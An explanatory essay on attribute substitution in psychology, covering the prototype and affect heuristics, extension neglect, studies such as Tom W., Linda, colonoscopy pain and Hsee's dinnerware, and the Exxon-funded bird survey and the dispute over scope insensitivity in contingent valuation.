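# The prototype heuristic, the affect heuristic and extension neglect as forms of attribute substitution

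## Attribute substitution: answering an easier question

People often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing the change, which psychologists call attribute substitution. Suppose an interviewer asks a student what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. She has no statistics to consult, but she remembers a few cases, perhaps a roommate whose relationship ended by October. If such cases come to mind readily, she names a high percentage. She believes she has estimated the proportion, but her answer reflects how easily she can recall quick breakups. The example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2012), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, a reprint of his 2002 Nobel lecture in economics.

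Psychologists and economists have both studied two substitutions of this kind. In the prototype heuristic, people judge a whole set by a typical member and neglect the set's size. In the affect heuristic, they judge a thing's value, risk or benefit by whether it feels good or bad. Both have practical consequences, for instance when a government asks citizens what protecting wildlife is worth to them.

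### The terms and the three conditions

The *target attribute* is the property a person is trying to judge, here the breakup rate. The *heuristic attribute* is the property she uses instead, here the ease of recalling breakups. These terms come from Kahneman and Shane Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first printed in 2002. By their definition, a person judges by heuristic when she replaces the target attribute with a related one that comes to mind more readily.

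*Accessibility* is how readily something comes to mind. People who see a display of lines have an immediate impression of their average length, but they have to work out the total length. People also automatically register some properties, including size, distance, loudness, similarity, and whether a thing is pleasant or unpleasant. Kahneman concedes that no general theory explains why some thoughts are more accessible than others. A researcher could therefore argue in a circle, calling an attribute accessible merely because it seems to have driven the answer. Measuring accessibility separately guards against this. People should take longer to judge an inaccessible attribute, and they should judge it less well while holding a string of digits in memory.

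Kahneman and Frederick's account sets three conditions for a substitution:

- The target attribute is hard to access. Nobody needs a substitute to answer "What is your birthday?" or "Are you thirsty?"
- A related attribute comes to mind easily, either because people register it automatically or because something has just brought it up.
- Deliberate thought does not reject the swap.

The condition about deliberate thought depends on a distinction between two kinds of mental process, which the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West labeled System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, as when we form an impression of a face. System 2 is slow and effortful, as when we do long division. It also checks what System 1 produces, but often only lightly. Frederick asked students how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than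 the ball. The answer people think of first is 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Kahneman reports that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong. These students could surely do the arithmetic, so most of the errors must have come from not checking.

On this account, an error of judgment therefore requires both a misleading impression and a failure to correct it. A person who notices the substitution may adjust or reject her answer. Evidence that people sometimes get such questions right can therefore refute the account only if they do so when nothing has prompted them to check.

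### The Tom W. study

The classic test of substitution is much older than the term. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1973) wrote a personality sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W. He is intelligent but not very creative, likes order and tidy systems, writes dull prose with an occasional pun or science-fiction touch, and has little sympathy for other people. They asked three groups different questions.

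The first group, 69 people, did not see the sketch. They estimated the *base rates*, the percentages of first-year graduate students in the United States who were enrolled in each of nine fields. A second group of 65 read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom W. was to the typical student in each. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, read the sketch and ranked the fields by how likely Tom W. was to be studying them. The experimenters told this last group that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, based on projective tests. These tests ask a person to respond freely to ambiguous material, and many psychologists distrust them.

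| Field | Estimated base rate | Mean similarity rank | Mean likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
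| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

A rank of 1 means most similar or most likely. The likelihood column closely matches the similarity column, with a correlation of .97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between judged likelihood and the base rates is −.65, so the students generally judged the bigger fields less likely. This negative correlation is partly a result of the design, because Kahneman and Tversky wrote the sketch to fit the smaller fields. They did this to set similarity against base rates, and the students' likelihood judgments followed similarity.

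Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging how bad this mistake is. The odds that Tom W. is in one field and not another equal the ratio of the two base rates multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the sketch would fit a student in the first field than one in the second. By the estimated base rates, humanities and education students outnumber computer science students by about 3 to 1, yet more than 95% of the psychology students ranked computer science higher. That ranking alone is defensible, because a sketch just over three times as typical of computer science students would justify it. The average ranking also put library science above humanities and education, which is harder to defend because the sketch would have to be nearly seven times as typical of library science students. The students did not trust the sketch that much. When asked how often a first choice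 based on projective tests would be correct, they gave a median answer of 23%. If the estimated base rates are accurate, someone who ignored the tests and always named humanities and education would be right 20% of the time.

Kahneman and Tversky's follow-up used five sketches of ninth-grade boys and showed that the result did not depend on one cleverly written sketch. The correlations between likelihood and similarity ranged from .88 to .96, while those between likelihood and base rates ranged from −.35 to .62, depending on whether the field that best fitted the boy was large or small. The experimenters told some participants that such predictions were right about 55% of the time and told others 27%. Participants in the second group were less confident, as they should have been, but their rankings were no closer to the base rates. The correlation between likelihood and base rates rose to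 .74 for a student called Don, about whom participants learned nothing.

People turned to the base rates for Don, so they evidently knew that the size of a field bears on likelihood, but they stopped using that knowledge once they had a description to go on. This helps answer the objection that people simply take "likely" to mean "similar" and so answer the question they think they heard. The psychology students were also slow to give up their first impression. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972), the preprint of the study, reports that the students next learned that Tom W. was training to teach handicapped children, and had to explain how his personality fitted that choice. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be wrong.

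### From group averages to one person's mind

The .97 correlation in the Tom W. study is between one group's average similarity rankings and another group's average likelihood rankings. Averaging cancels out individual differences, so the two sets of averages can agree almost perfectly even when individuals' rankings agree much less.

The table allows a rough estimate of the correlation for individual students. Anyone who ranks nine fields without ties uses the numbers 1 to 9, which have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.58. The mean likelihood ranks have a standard deviation of 1.81. The ratio, .70, is the average correlation between one student's ranking and the ranking of the whole group. Multiplying by .97 gives about .68 for the average correlation between one student's likelihood ranking and the similarity group's mean ranking. That is high, and it supports Kahneman's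 point in defense of the study that the average ranks would not spread so widely if the students had not largely agreed. But it leaves more than half of the variation in a typical student's ranking unexplained. Some of that variation may come from the student's own picture of what law students are like, which would still be substitution, and some may come from other considerations.

The study is strong evidence that the students judged mainly by similarity and did not use base rates as they should have. It does not establish that each student unknowingly swapped one question for another, because a student who consciously decided that the sketch was good evidence would have produced much the same ranking.

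Shah and Oppenheimer (2008), in *Heuristics Made Easy*, say that to demonstrate that people answer an easier question in place of the one asked, researchers should show that the substitute is the only cue people use and check that the substitute question is in fact easier. They find that much of the literature skips these steps. One of their examples is the claim that people judge how familiar a face or a word is by how much they like it, although liking explains only a modest part of the variation in familiarity ratings. Oppenheimer had co-written one of the papers making that claim. The Tom W. study meets the first requirement well, at least for averages, but the second is assumed.

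Kahneman describes a 1988 experiment in which Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked college students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the last month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost unrelated. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to .66. Each student gave both answers, and the experimenters changed only the order of the questions, and with it the accessibility of thoughts about dating. This is better evidence that accessibility plays a causal role than any correlation between averages. It does not settle whether the students knew that dating was influencing their happiness ratings, since a student who has just reported on his love life may reasonably think he is meant to take it into account.

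### Asking for prices, and who sees which version

Economists face a hard target attribute whenever they need to value something that nobody sells. *Contingent valuation* is a survey method for such goods. Interviewers describe a program, such as one to keep migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds, and ask each respondent for their *willingness to pay* (WTP), the most they say they would pay for it. Economists can then use the answers to estimate a total for the whole population and compare it with the program's cost.

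Few people have a price for bird protection in mind, so the first condition for substitution is easily met. A feeling about a drowning bird, however, comes at once. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the 2003 journal version of his lecture, Kahneman treats willingness to pay as the target attribute and proposes the emotion attached to the image of the bird as the heuristic attribute.

The results of such a survey depend a good deal on whether each person sees one version of the question and the researcher compares groups (a *between-subjects* design), or each person sees several versions (a *within-subjects* design). Kahneman reports an experiment by Jonathan Alevy and colleagues in which people bid on baseball cards. One lot held only good cards, and the other held the same cards plus a few in poor condition. Less experienced traders who saw just one lot bid an average of $4.05 for the smaller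 lot and $1.82 for the larger. When bidders saw both lots together, they bid more for the larger lot, an average of $3.32 compared with $2.89 for the smaller.

When people see both lots, they can tell that one contains the other, and they apply a rule they already accept. A within-subjects design is therefore poorly suited to studying intuition, because it supplies the hint whose absence produces the error. The drawback of a between-subjects design is that the inconsistency appears only between groups, so the researcher has to infer that any one bidder would have shown it. Critics who want to know what people value on reflection have some reason to prefer the side-by-side comparison, but separate groups are better for predicting what people will do when they see one lot, or one charity appeal, by itself.

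### From three heuristics to a general mechanism

The research that led to the idea of attribute substitution began with a survey of experts. In 1969 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 84 people at meetings of psychologists, including some who had written statistics textbooks, about the reliability of research results. Kahneman and Frederick recall that the respondents trusted small samples too much, though most could have worked out the correct answers with a quick calculation.

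By 1974 Tversky and Kahneman had three heuristics to explain errors like these. *Representativeness* is judging probability by similarity, as with Tom W. *Availability* is judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind, as with the breakups. *Anchoring* is the influence of a starting number on a later estimate. They did not define heuristics in general. The 2002 definition filled that gap and changed the list. Representativeness and availability fit the definition, but anchoring does not, because an anchor makes a particular value of the target attribute more accessible rather than substituting another attribute. The definition also extends beyond judgments of uncertain events to prices, moral verdicts and optical illusions, so there is no longer a fixed list of heuristics. Shah and Oppenheimer's complaint is partly about this breadth.

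In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman argued that affect belongs beside representativeness and availability as a general-purpose heuristic attribute, because nearly everything a person encounters triggers some good or bad feeling, whether or not the person is aware of it. He attributed the delay in recognizing this to the intellectual fashion of the early 1970s, when social psychologists took emotional bias for granted and errors that involved no emotion were the new idea.

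The prototype heuristic extends representativeness from judging the probability that a person belongs to a category to judging any total over the members of a set. It can also work with the affect heuristic. In Kahneman's interpretation of the bird survey, respondents imagine one bird in place of thousands and convert their feeling about it into a sum of money.

| | Target attribute | Heuristic attribute put in its place |
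|---|---|---|
| Prototype heuristic | An extensional attribute, which aggregates over a set (the value of saving all the birds) | A prototype attribute, which belongs to the typical member (the value of saving one such bird) |
| Affect heuristic | The value, risk or benefit of a thing (what a bird program is worth) | One's affect toward the thing (distress at a bird in oil) |

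## The prototype heuristic and extension neglect

The prototype heuristic roughly substitutes an average for a sum. Suppose three secondhand books are worth $2, $5 and $8 to a student. Their total value, $15, is an extensional attribute of the set, and their average value, $5, is a prototype attribute. An extensional attribute need not be a simple sum. A second guidebook to Lisbon adds less value to a collection than the first, but if it is worth anything, it cannot make the collection worth less.

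People pick up a typical shape as readily as the average length of a set of lines. Kahneman cites experiments by Michael Posner and Steven Keele, who showed people many distorted versions of a single shape. The participants later believed they had often seen the undistorted shape, which had never appeared.

If people judge a set by its average when the question calls for its total, they should make two errors:

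- *Extension neglect.* Give the student three more books, again worth $2, $5 and $8. The total doubles to $30, but the average is still $5, so someone who goes by the average will not care about the extra books.
- *Violations of monotonicity.* Give her one extra book worth $4 instead. The total rises to $19 and the average falls to $4.75, so someone who goes by the average will value the larger set less.

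Kahneman considers complete extension neglect too strict a test of the prototype heuristic. Most educated people know that size matters, and if even a few of them act on that knowledge, a large enough study will find some effect of size. He regards violations of monotonicity as the strongest evidence for the heuristic, and these can occur even when people give size some weight.

### Weighing evidence from an urn

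Kahneman applies the idea to evidence as well as to goods. One urn holds 70% red balls and 30% white, and another holds 30% red and 70% white. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a sample from it. The task is to judge how likely it is that the sample came from the mostly red urn.

By Bayes' rule, each red ball multiplies the odds in favor of the mostly red urn by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each white ball divides them by the same number. A white ball therefore cancels a red one, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Three red balls and no white give odds of (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.93. Seven red and three white give (7/3)⁴, about 29.6 to 1, or 0.97.

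The larger sample is better evidence, but the smaller one looks stronger because all its balls are red. The larger sample consists of the smaller one plus four red balls and three white ones, which are weak evidence for the same urn (odds of 7 to 3). Adding these seven balls strengthens the evidence but lowers the proportion of red from 100% to 70%. Kahneman says that this example is fictitious. He uses it to illustrate a pattern that he and Tversky found in 1972 and that Dale Griffin and Tversky found again 20 years later.

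### Remembered pain

A painful episode is a set of moments, and its duration is the size of the set. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) had patients undergoing colonoscopy rate their pain every minute and afterward judge the total pain of the procedure. According to Kahneman, the procedures lasted from 4 to 66 minutes, but the correlation between duration and the patients' later judgments was only .03. Those judgments correlated .67 with the average of the worst rating and the rating just before the end.

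These patients were judging total pain, which ought to depend on duration, whereas someone asked "How painful was it?" could reasonably answer about intensity alone. However, nobody assigned the patients to long or short procedures. If doctors worked more slowly when they were being gentle, the long procedures would have been milder, and this could have hidden an effect of duration.

A randomized trial avoids that problem. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) studied 682 outpatients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end. Kahneman describes this as about a minute with the instrument held still, which was uncomfortable but kept the procedure from ending in severe pain. These patients remembered the whole procedure more favorably than the others did, despite the extra discomfort.

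Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) showed in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* that people will choose extra pain. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then for 30 seconds more, while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15°C, which is still unpleasant. When the students then chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the long one, even though the short one involved less pain.

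The details support an explanation based on how the trial ended. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point meter during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with only five of the 11 who felt little or no relief. Seventeen of the 32 students correctly said that the long trial lasted longer, but they apparently did not use that knowledge, since the students' choices correlated .80 with their comparisons of overall discomfort and only .16 with their comparisons of duration. In a repetition without the discomfort meter, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

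Later evidence supports the importance of the worst and final moments. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined the available studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* and found that these moments had a large effect under every condition examined. This effect was stronger than those of duration, the beginning and the least intense moment.

### Dinnerware, and a rival explanation

Christopher Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students how much they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all in good condition. The other had the same 24 plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more good pieces. Students who saw only one set offered an average of $32.69 for the smaller and $23.25 for the larger. Students who saw both offered an average of $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger.

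The result looks like averaging, because the broken pieces lower the quality of the typical piece. Hsee instead proposed that shoppers judge how the set compares with a reference point, here a complete set, because that is easier to evaluate than the number of usable pieces. A shopper who sees only one set doesn't know whether 31 good pieces is a lot, but she can see at once that 31 out of 40 is bad.

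Hsee's ice cream study separates these explanations better than the dinnerware study, in which the share of good pieces is also the average quality of a piece. Students who saw only one serving offered $2.26 for 7 ounces of ice cream overflowing a 5-ounce cup, but $1.66 for 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup. Students who saw both offered more for the 8 ounces. Every spoonful is equally good, so no inferior part lowers the average of the larger serving. Students still substituted an easy attribute (how full the cup is) for a harder one (how much ice cream it holds), but fullness is not a prototype attribute. Hsee's explanation therefore covers both studies, while averaging covers only the dinnerware study.

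Vonasch and colleagues (2023) called their replication of Hsee's work "mostly successful." *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reported results for 403 participants. When each person saw only one dinnerware set, the prices for the two sets differed by .76 standard deviations, compared with .97 in Hsee's study. When people saw both sets, the preference for the larger one nearly vanished, at .09 on a slightly different measure, compared with .37 originally.

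This weak result matters because the reversal shows that people regard the lower price as a mistake. If they barely pay more for the larger set even when they can see that it contains the smaller one, perhaps they do not want six cups and a single saucer mixed in with nine broken pieces, and their low offers were not a mistake. The baseball-card bidders are better evidence because they did reverse themselves.

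### Linda and James

In the best-known of these problems, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Many people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The set of all bank tellers is larger, but its typical member is less like Linda.

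Critics reply that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, reproduces an answer to this objection. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version in which each person saw only one of the two descriptions among the options to rank. People still ranked the feminist bank teller as more likely, with a mean rank of 3.3 compared with 4.4 for the bank teller.

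Ralph Hertwig suggested instead that people read "bank tellers and feminists" as including anyone who is either, as they would "friends and colleagues" on a guest list. He and Kahneman tested this with Barbara Mellers as arbiter (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*). They asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description, and gave some groups the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists." The clearer wording removed the effect in one of three experiments, where average estimates were 21.8 for the combination and 21.4 for bank tellers alone. The effect remained in the other two.

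Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. They also used a second sketch from the original study, about James, who grew up in a bohemian family, dropped out of college and traveled to Asia to learn crafts.

| Average estimate out of 100 people | Linda (bank teller, feminist) | James (Republican, artist) |
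|---|---|---|
| Unlikely category alone | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, worded with "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, worded with "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

The wording made no real difference, which counts against Hertwig's explanation. But the error appeared only for Linda, not for James. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman said there were no documented exceptions to the error when separate groups judged the options, and James now appears to be one. A theory of judgment by resemblance should explain why a Republican artist seems no better a match for James than a Republican does, but the replication does not settle this.

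### When size counts

Kahneman expects people to take the size of a set into account if they know it, something reminds them that it matters, and they can tell that their first impression left it out. Experiments on the Linda problem fit this. *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure* reports that giving people a reference class, a definite group to count within, reduces errors whether the question asks for frequencies or probabilities. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, mild incentives also lowered the error rate, and it fell sharply when participants could consult one another, especially in groups of three.

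A number also has to mean something to the reader. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) point out in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions* that anyone can see an annual death rate of .0004% is low, because of all the zeros. Large counts of animals are harder to interpret without another count for comparison.

Even when people use size, they seem to use it wrongly. Suppose someone would pay $20 to restore all the dolphins in a coastal preserve and $4 to restore all the snails. If the loss grows from 25% to 75% of each population, a reasonable payment rises by about $10 for the dolphins and $2 for the snails, because the value of the species should be multiplied by the size of the loss. The payment need not be exactly proportional to the loss, since the last few dolphins may be especially precious, but a larger loss should raise the payment more for a species that the person values more.

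Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade describe unpublished research in which Kahneman and Ilana Ritov gave people messages such as one reporting that a preserve's dolphin population had fallen by 50%. The messages varied in the popularity of the species and the size of the decline. Some people rated the importance of the problem, and others said how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund they would divert to the species. On both measures, a larger decline raised the response by nearly the same amount for popular and unpopular species, so people were adding the effects of the two factors when they should have multiplied them.

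Kahneman calls this the *additive extension effect* and reports the same pattern in judgments of unpleasant sounds, painful pressure and the probability of predictions. He suggests that people start with an impression of the typical case and adjust it slightly for size, as if reasoning that a procedure was quite painful but at least it was short. That is plausible, though the response scales may also contribute to the pattern. Someone who already gives most of the $40 to dolphins after a small decline can give only a little more after a large one, and ratings already near the top of a scale can't rise much either.

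### One mechanism or several?

Kahneman argues for a single mechanism because these tasks are so different. Other researchers have proposed separate explanations for base-rate neglect, duration neglect and survey answers that ignore quantity, but he objects that each fits only its own task. A misunderstanding of the word "and" might explain the answers to the Linda problem, but it cannot explain why students chose more time in cold water or offered less for more dinnerware.

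This is a good reason to look for a common explanation, but it does not show that people are averaging in every case. Other rules also ignore size. Carol Varey and Kahneman gave people series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else at five-minute intervals. One series was 2-5-8 and another was 2-5-8-4. Here is how four rules would score them:

| Rule | 2-5-8 | Same ratings, each lasting twice as long | 2-5-8-4 |
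|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 30 | 19 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The last three rules all produce extension neglect, and two of them also make the longer episode seem better. Kahneman and colleagues report that people judged 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. Adding the 4 lowers the ordinary average only slightly, so the peak-end rule fits this result better. Across all the series in that study, peak and end together explained 94% of the variation in judgments, and duration explained only another 3%.

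The peak-end rule averages two moments that are not typical of the episode, the most extreme and the last. An episode rated 8-8-8-4 gets the same score as one rated 2-5-8-4, although the typical moment of the first is much worse. Unlike an average of all the moments, the score also depends on their order, since 8-5-2 scores 5 and 2-5-8 scores 8. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade try to bring the rule under the prototype heuristic by saying that the ending strongly influences which moment people treat as prototypical. That makes "prototype" mean little more than whatever moment comes to represent the episode. The 1993 paper describes the rule more cautiously, as one case of people using selected moments as proxies for the whole. It also lists other features expected to matter, including how fast the discomfort improves and, in some cases, how the episode begins.

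For some experiences, a real average may predict people's ratings better. Li and Lapate (2022), in a conference poster, reported that people's later ratings of a varied emotional sequence depended most on the average feeling, weighted by how long each part lasted. They describe this as a peak-end effect without duration neglect. But doubling the length of every part would leave this weighted average unchanged, so people can take the relative lengths of the parts into account and still ignore the total length of the experience.

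People may use another rule when the members of a set differ in kind. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade cite a study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky in which people estimated how many Stanford students major in either English or geography. The estimates were barely higher than those for the larger of the two majors. This is close to judging by the maximum, a rule that neglects size but never makes a larger set look worse than a smaller one.

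The evidence therefore supports several related shortcuts better than a single averaging process. In each, people represent the set by something that comes easily to mind and give too little weight to the set's size. They use a resemblance for Linda, two moments for a colonoscopy, and perhaps a reference point for dinnerware. When a set's members are much alike, as with thousands of birds of the same species, the average and the maximum are nearly the same, so a survey about such a set can reveal extension neglect without showing which of these rules people used.

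## The bird study and the dispute over insensitivity to scope

In May and June 1991, shoppers at two malls in Georgia wrote down how much their households would pay each year for a program to keep wild birds from dying in oil ponds. Some read that the program would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. This is the best-known case of *insensitivity to scope*, a form of extension neglect in which the amount people say they would pay barely rises with the quantity of the good.

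### A survey paid for by Exxon

The study grew out of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989. That year a US appeals court ruled that polluters could owe damages for lost nonuse value if it could be measured reliably. Nonuse value is what a clean coast or a flock of birds is worth to people apart from any use they make of it. Contingent valuation was the main way to measure it, so Exxon had a large financial interest in whether the method worked. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported two experiments that Exxon had funded.

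In the 2010 edition, Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes that the team chose its topics without pressure or guidance from Exxon. William Desvousges recalls that their proposal responded to a list of research ideas from the company, and that he expected the bird survey to pass the test. Exxon's interest is a reason to check the design closely, and the monograph gives enough detail to do that.

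The questionnaire described waterfowl that died in waste-oil ponds in the Central Flyway, a migration route across the middle of the country. New federal rules would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, and oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers. After a reminder to consider their income and expenses, respondents stated the most their household would agree to pay for the nets each year through higher prices. The researchers chose Georgia because it lies outside the flyway, so few respondents would have hunted or watched these birds.

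The team assigned the three versions at random and collected 1,205 questionnaires. They excluded 350 answers, or 29%. Of those, 206 contained no dollar amount, and 49 gave amounts the researchers considered too large to be credible. The other 95 were answers of $0 with a reason the researchers took as a protest, such as that higher prices were a bad way to pay.

| Birds saved each year | Share of the flyway's birds, as described | Usable answers | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
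|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | 288 | $80 | $25 | $187 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | 286 | $78 | $25 | $132 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | 281 | $88 | $25 | $166 |

### What the numbers rule out

The data from this study are too noisy to show that the number of birds made no difference, though people often cite the study as proof of that. The standard deviations are about twice the means, because a few people offered hundreds of dollars while half offered $25 or less. The standard error of the $8 difference between the smallest and largest programs is √(187²/288 + 166²/281), or about $15, so a rough 95% interval runs from −$21 to $37.

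The true average for 200,000 birds could be as much as 46% higher than the average for 2,000. It is very unlikely to be twice as high, although the number of birds is a hundred times as large.

Desvousges and colleagues also estimated the averages with statistical models that took account of respondents' characteristics. The model they preferred, because it fitted the data better, gave $59, $59 and $71. Another gave $81, $80 and $123, and the difference between the largest program and the others was marginally significant at the 10% level. They calculated that the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 birds in the preferred model would have been significant with samples of about 1,000. So a larger study might well have found some effect of scope, but probably a small one.

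### The oil-spill experiment

In the companion experiment, one group valued local response centers that would prevent 90% of the environmental damage from oil spills of less than 50,000 gallons. Another group valued the same centers plus regional ones that would prevent 75% of the damage from larger spills. People offered an average of $144 for the smaller program (275 usable answers) and $95 for the larger (282), even though the larger program includes the smaller one and should be worth at least as much. The rough 95% interval for this $49 difference is $15 to $83.

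Averaging could explain this. The regional centers were less effective than the local ones, so adding them lowered the program's average effectiveness, much as broken saucers lowered the average quality of Hsee's dinnerware. But the median answer was $50 for both programs, so a few large answers may explain the gap.

The researchers also gave another 790 people a price between $10 and $1,000 a year and asked whether their household would pay it. About 50% said yes to the smaller program and 52% to the larger, a difference that was not significant. This question format had its own problem, since 34% of the people offered the $1,000 price accepted it, while only 3% of those who named their own amount went that high.

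### One bird in oil

Kahneman and colleagues explain the bird result with the prototype heuristic. They argue that people picture one bird trapped in oil and decide how much they would pay based on how it makes them feel. That picture is much the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are dying, so people offer similar amounts.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly, because the versions differed only in the number of birds, not in how vivid or upsetting the description was. The same flat pattern would appear if people named an amount they regarded as a decent contribution to a good cause.

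Economists have two standard reasons why a larger program might not be worth much more. The first is income, since someone who has spent most of her money on the first birds has little left for the rest. Kahneman and colleagues reject this because the payments are so small. The second is substitution, meaning that once some birds are safe, saving others may matter less. They reply that reminding people of substitutes hardly changes their answers. They also point out that polluters would benefit if cleaning a few lakes satisfied the public's demand for clean lakes.

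Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, defend the substitution argument. They say intuitions about ordinary shopping mislead here because shoppers choose quantities at given prices, whereas a government sets one quantity of wildlife protection for everyone. In British data, when the price of clothing doubles, people buy only about 8% more food, so the two look like weak substitutes. But the same data imply that if a government fixed the quantities, providing 1% more clothing would lower what people would pay for extra food by about 2.6%, and providing 1% more food would lower what they would pay for extra clothing by about 7%. Substitution between public goods can therefore be much stronger than it looks.

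The bird results would require an extreme version of this. An average of $80 for 2,000 birds is 4 cents a bird. If the next 198,000 birds are worth only $8 more, each is worth about a thousandth as much as one of the first 2,000. Even if the increase were $37, the top of the 95% interval, each of the first birds would be worth about 200 times as much as each later one. People's concern would have to fade almost completely after the program had saved 0.02% of the flyway's 8.5 million birds. That is possible, but it is hard to see why anyone would value birds this way.

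### The add-up test

The economist Peter Diamond and his colleagues proposed a stricter test that can help separate fading concern from neglect of quantity. For any two goods A and B:

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, for someone who already has A and has paid for it)

This follows from the meaning of willingness to pay. If a person buys A at the highest price she would pay, she is exactly as well off as before. If she then buys B at the highest price she would pay, she is still exactly as well off. The two payments together must therefore be the most she would pay for both. If the researcher lets her keep the first payment, the equation needs a correction for the extra income, which is small when the payments are small.

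Respondents offered $80 to protect 2,000 birds and $88 to protect 200,000, so protecting the other 198,000 should be worth $8 to them once the first 2,000 are protected. If concern fades as the number of birds grows, a new group told that nets already protect 2,000 birds should offer about $8 for the rest. If people are paying for the image of one bird in oil, the new group should offer close to $80 again. Desvousges and colleagues did not ask this question, so their survey cannot settle which explanation is right.

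Carson and Hanemann reasonably doubt that the test is practical, because respondents must pretend that they already have one good and have paid for it. They also offer a counterexample about hotels. A traveler would pay $50 for a shabby room when nothing else is available. Once she has that room and her employer has reimbursed her, she would pay $200 for a luxury room. The test implies that she would pay $250 for both, which sounds absurd because she needs only one room.

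But the example does not refute the test. If the traveler already has a room and would still pay $200 to move to the luxury room, the luxury room must be worth about $250 to someone with no room. A traveler who would pay only $200 for both rooms should pay only $150 to upgrade. If she says $200 in both cases, she has forgotten that she already has a room, and the test is meant to detect this kind of inconsistency.

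Kahneman and colleagues cite a survey by Kemp and Maxwell as a clear failure of the test. People offered $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when asked about that alone. When respondents instead stated a payment for environmental programs in general and then divided it among narrower causes, they gave the same protection $0.29. This gap of nearly 300 to 1 suggests that the procedure itself largely determined the answer. Economists expect a good to be worth less when it comes later in a sequence, because people have already bought substitutes and have less money left, but respondents in the second procedure were dividing a single payment.

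### Percentages, malls and separate groups

Defenders of contingent valuation have several objections to the bird study. Carson, Flores and Meade (2001), in *Contingent Valuation*, point to the percentages in its questionnaire. A respondent who cared about the share of the population at risk would have seen "much less than 1 percent," "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent," which all sound small. The study's researchers had included the percentages because people in earlier focus groups tried to work them out themselves.

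The objection is strong for the two smaller programs, since their descriptions are nearly the same, but weaker for the largest. Two percent is more than double any share below 1%, so people who valued birds in proportion to the share saved should have offered more than twice as much for 200,000 birds as for 20,000. A doubling is very unlikely here too, since a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −$15 to $35. Still, clearer percentages may make people's answers more sensitive to scope. Carson and Hanemann mention a replication by Hanemann and Felipe Vásquez that compared 1% of the population with 10% and found a significant effect of scope.

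Carson and colleagues also criticize how the team ran the survey. Shoppers filled in a short questionnaire on their own, whereas the best surveys use trained interviewers, pictures and a detailed account of the program. Mall shoppers do not represent the country, so the $80 figure is not a valid basis for calculating national damages. But random assignment made the three groups comparable, so the unusual sample does not explain why their answers were so similar. Careless reading is a more serious possibility, because people who skim a questionnaire may miss the number of birds. The open-ended question is a weaker explanation, since the yes-or-no version of the oil-spill survey also showed no clear effect of scope.

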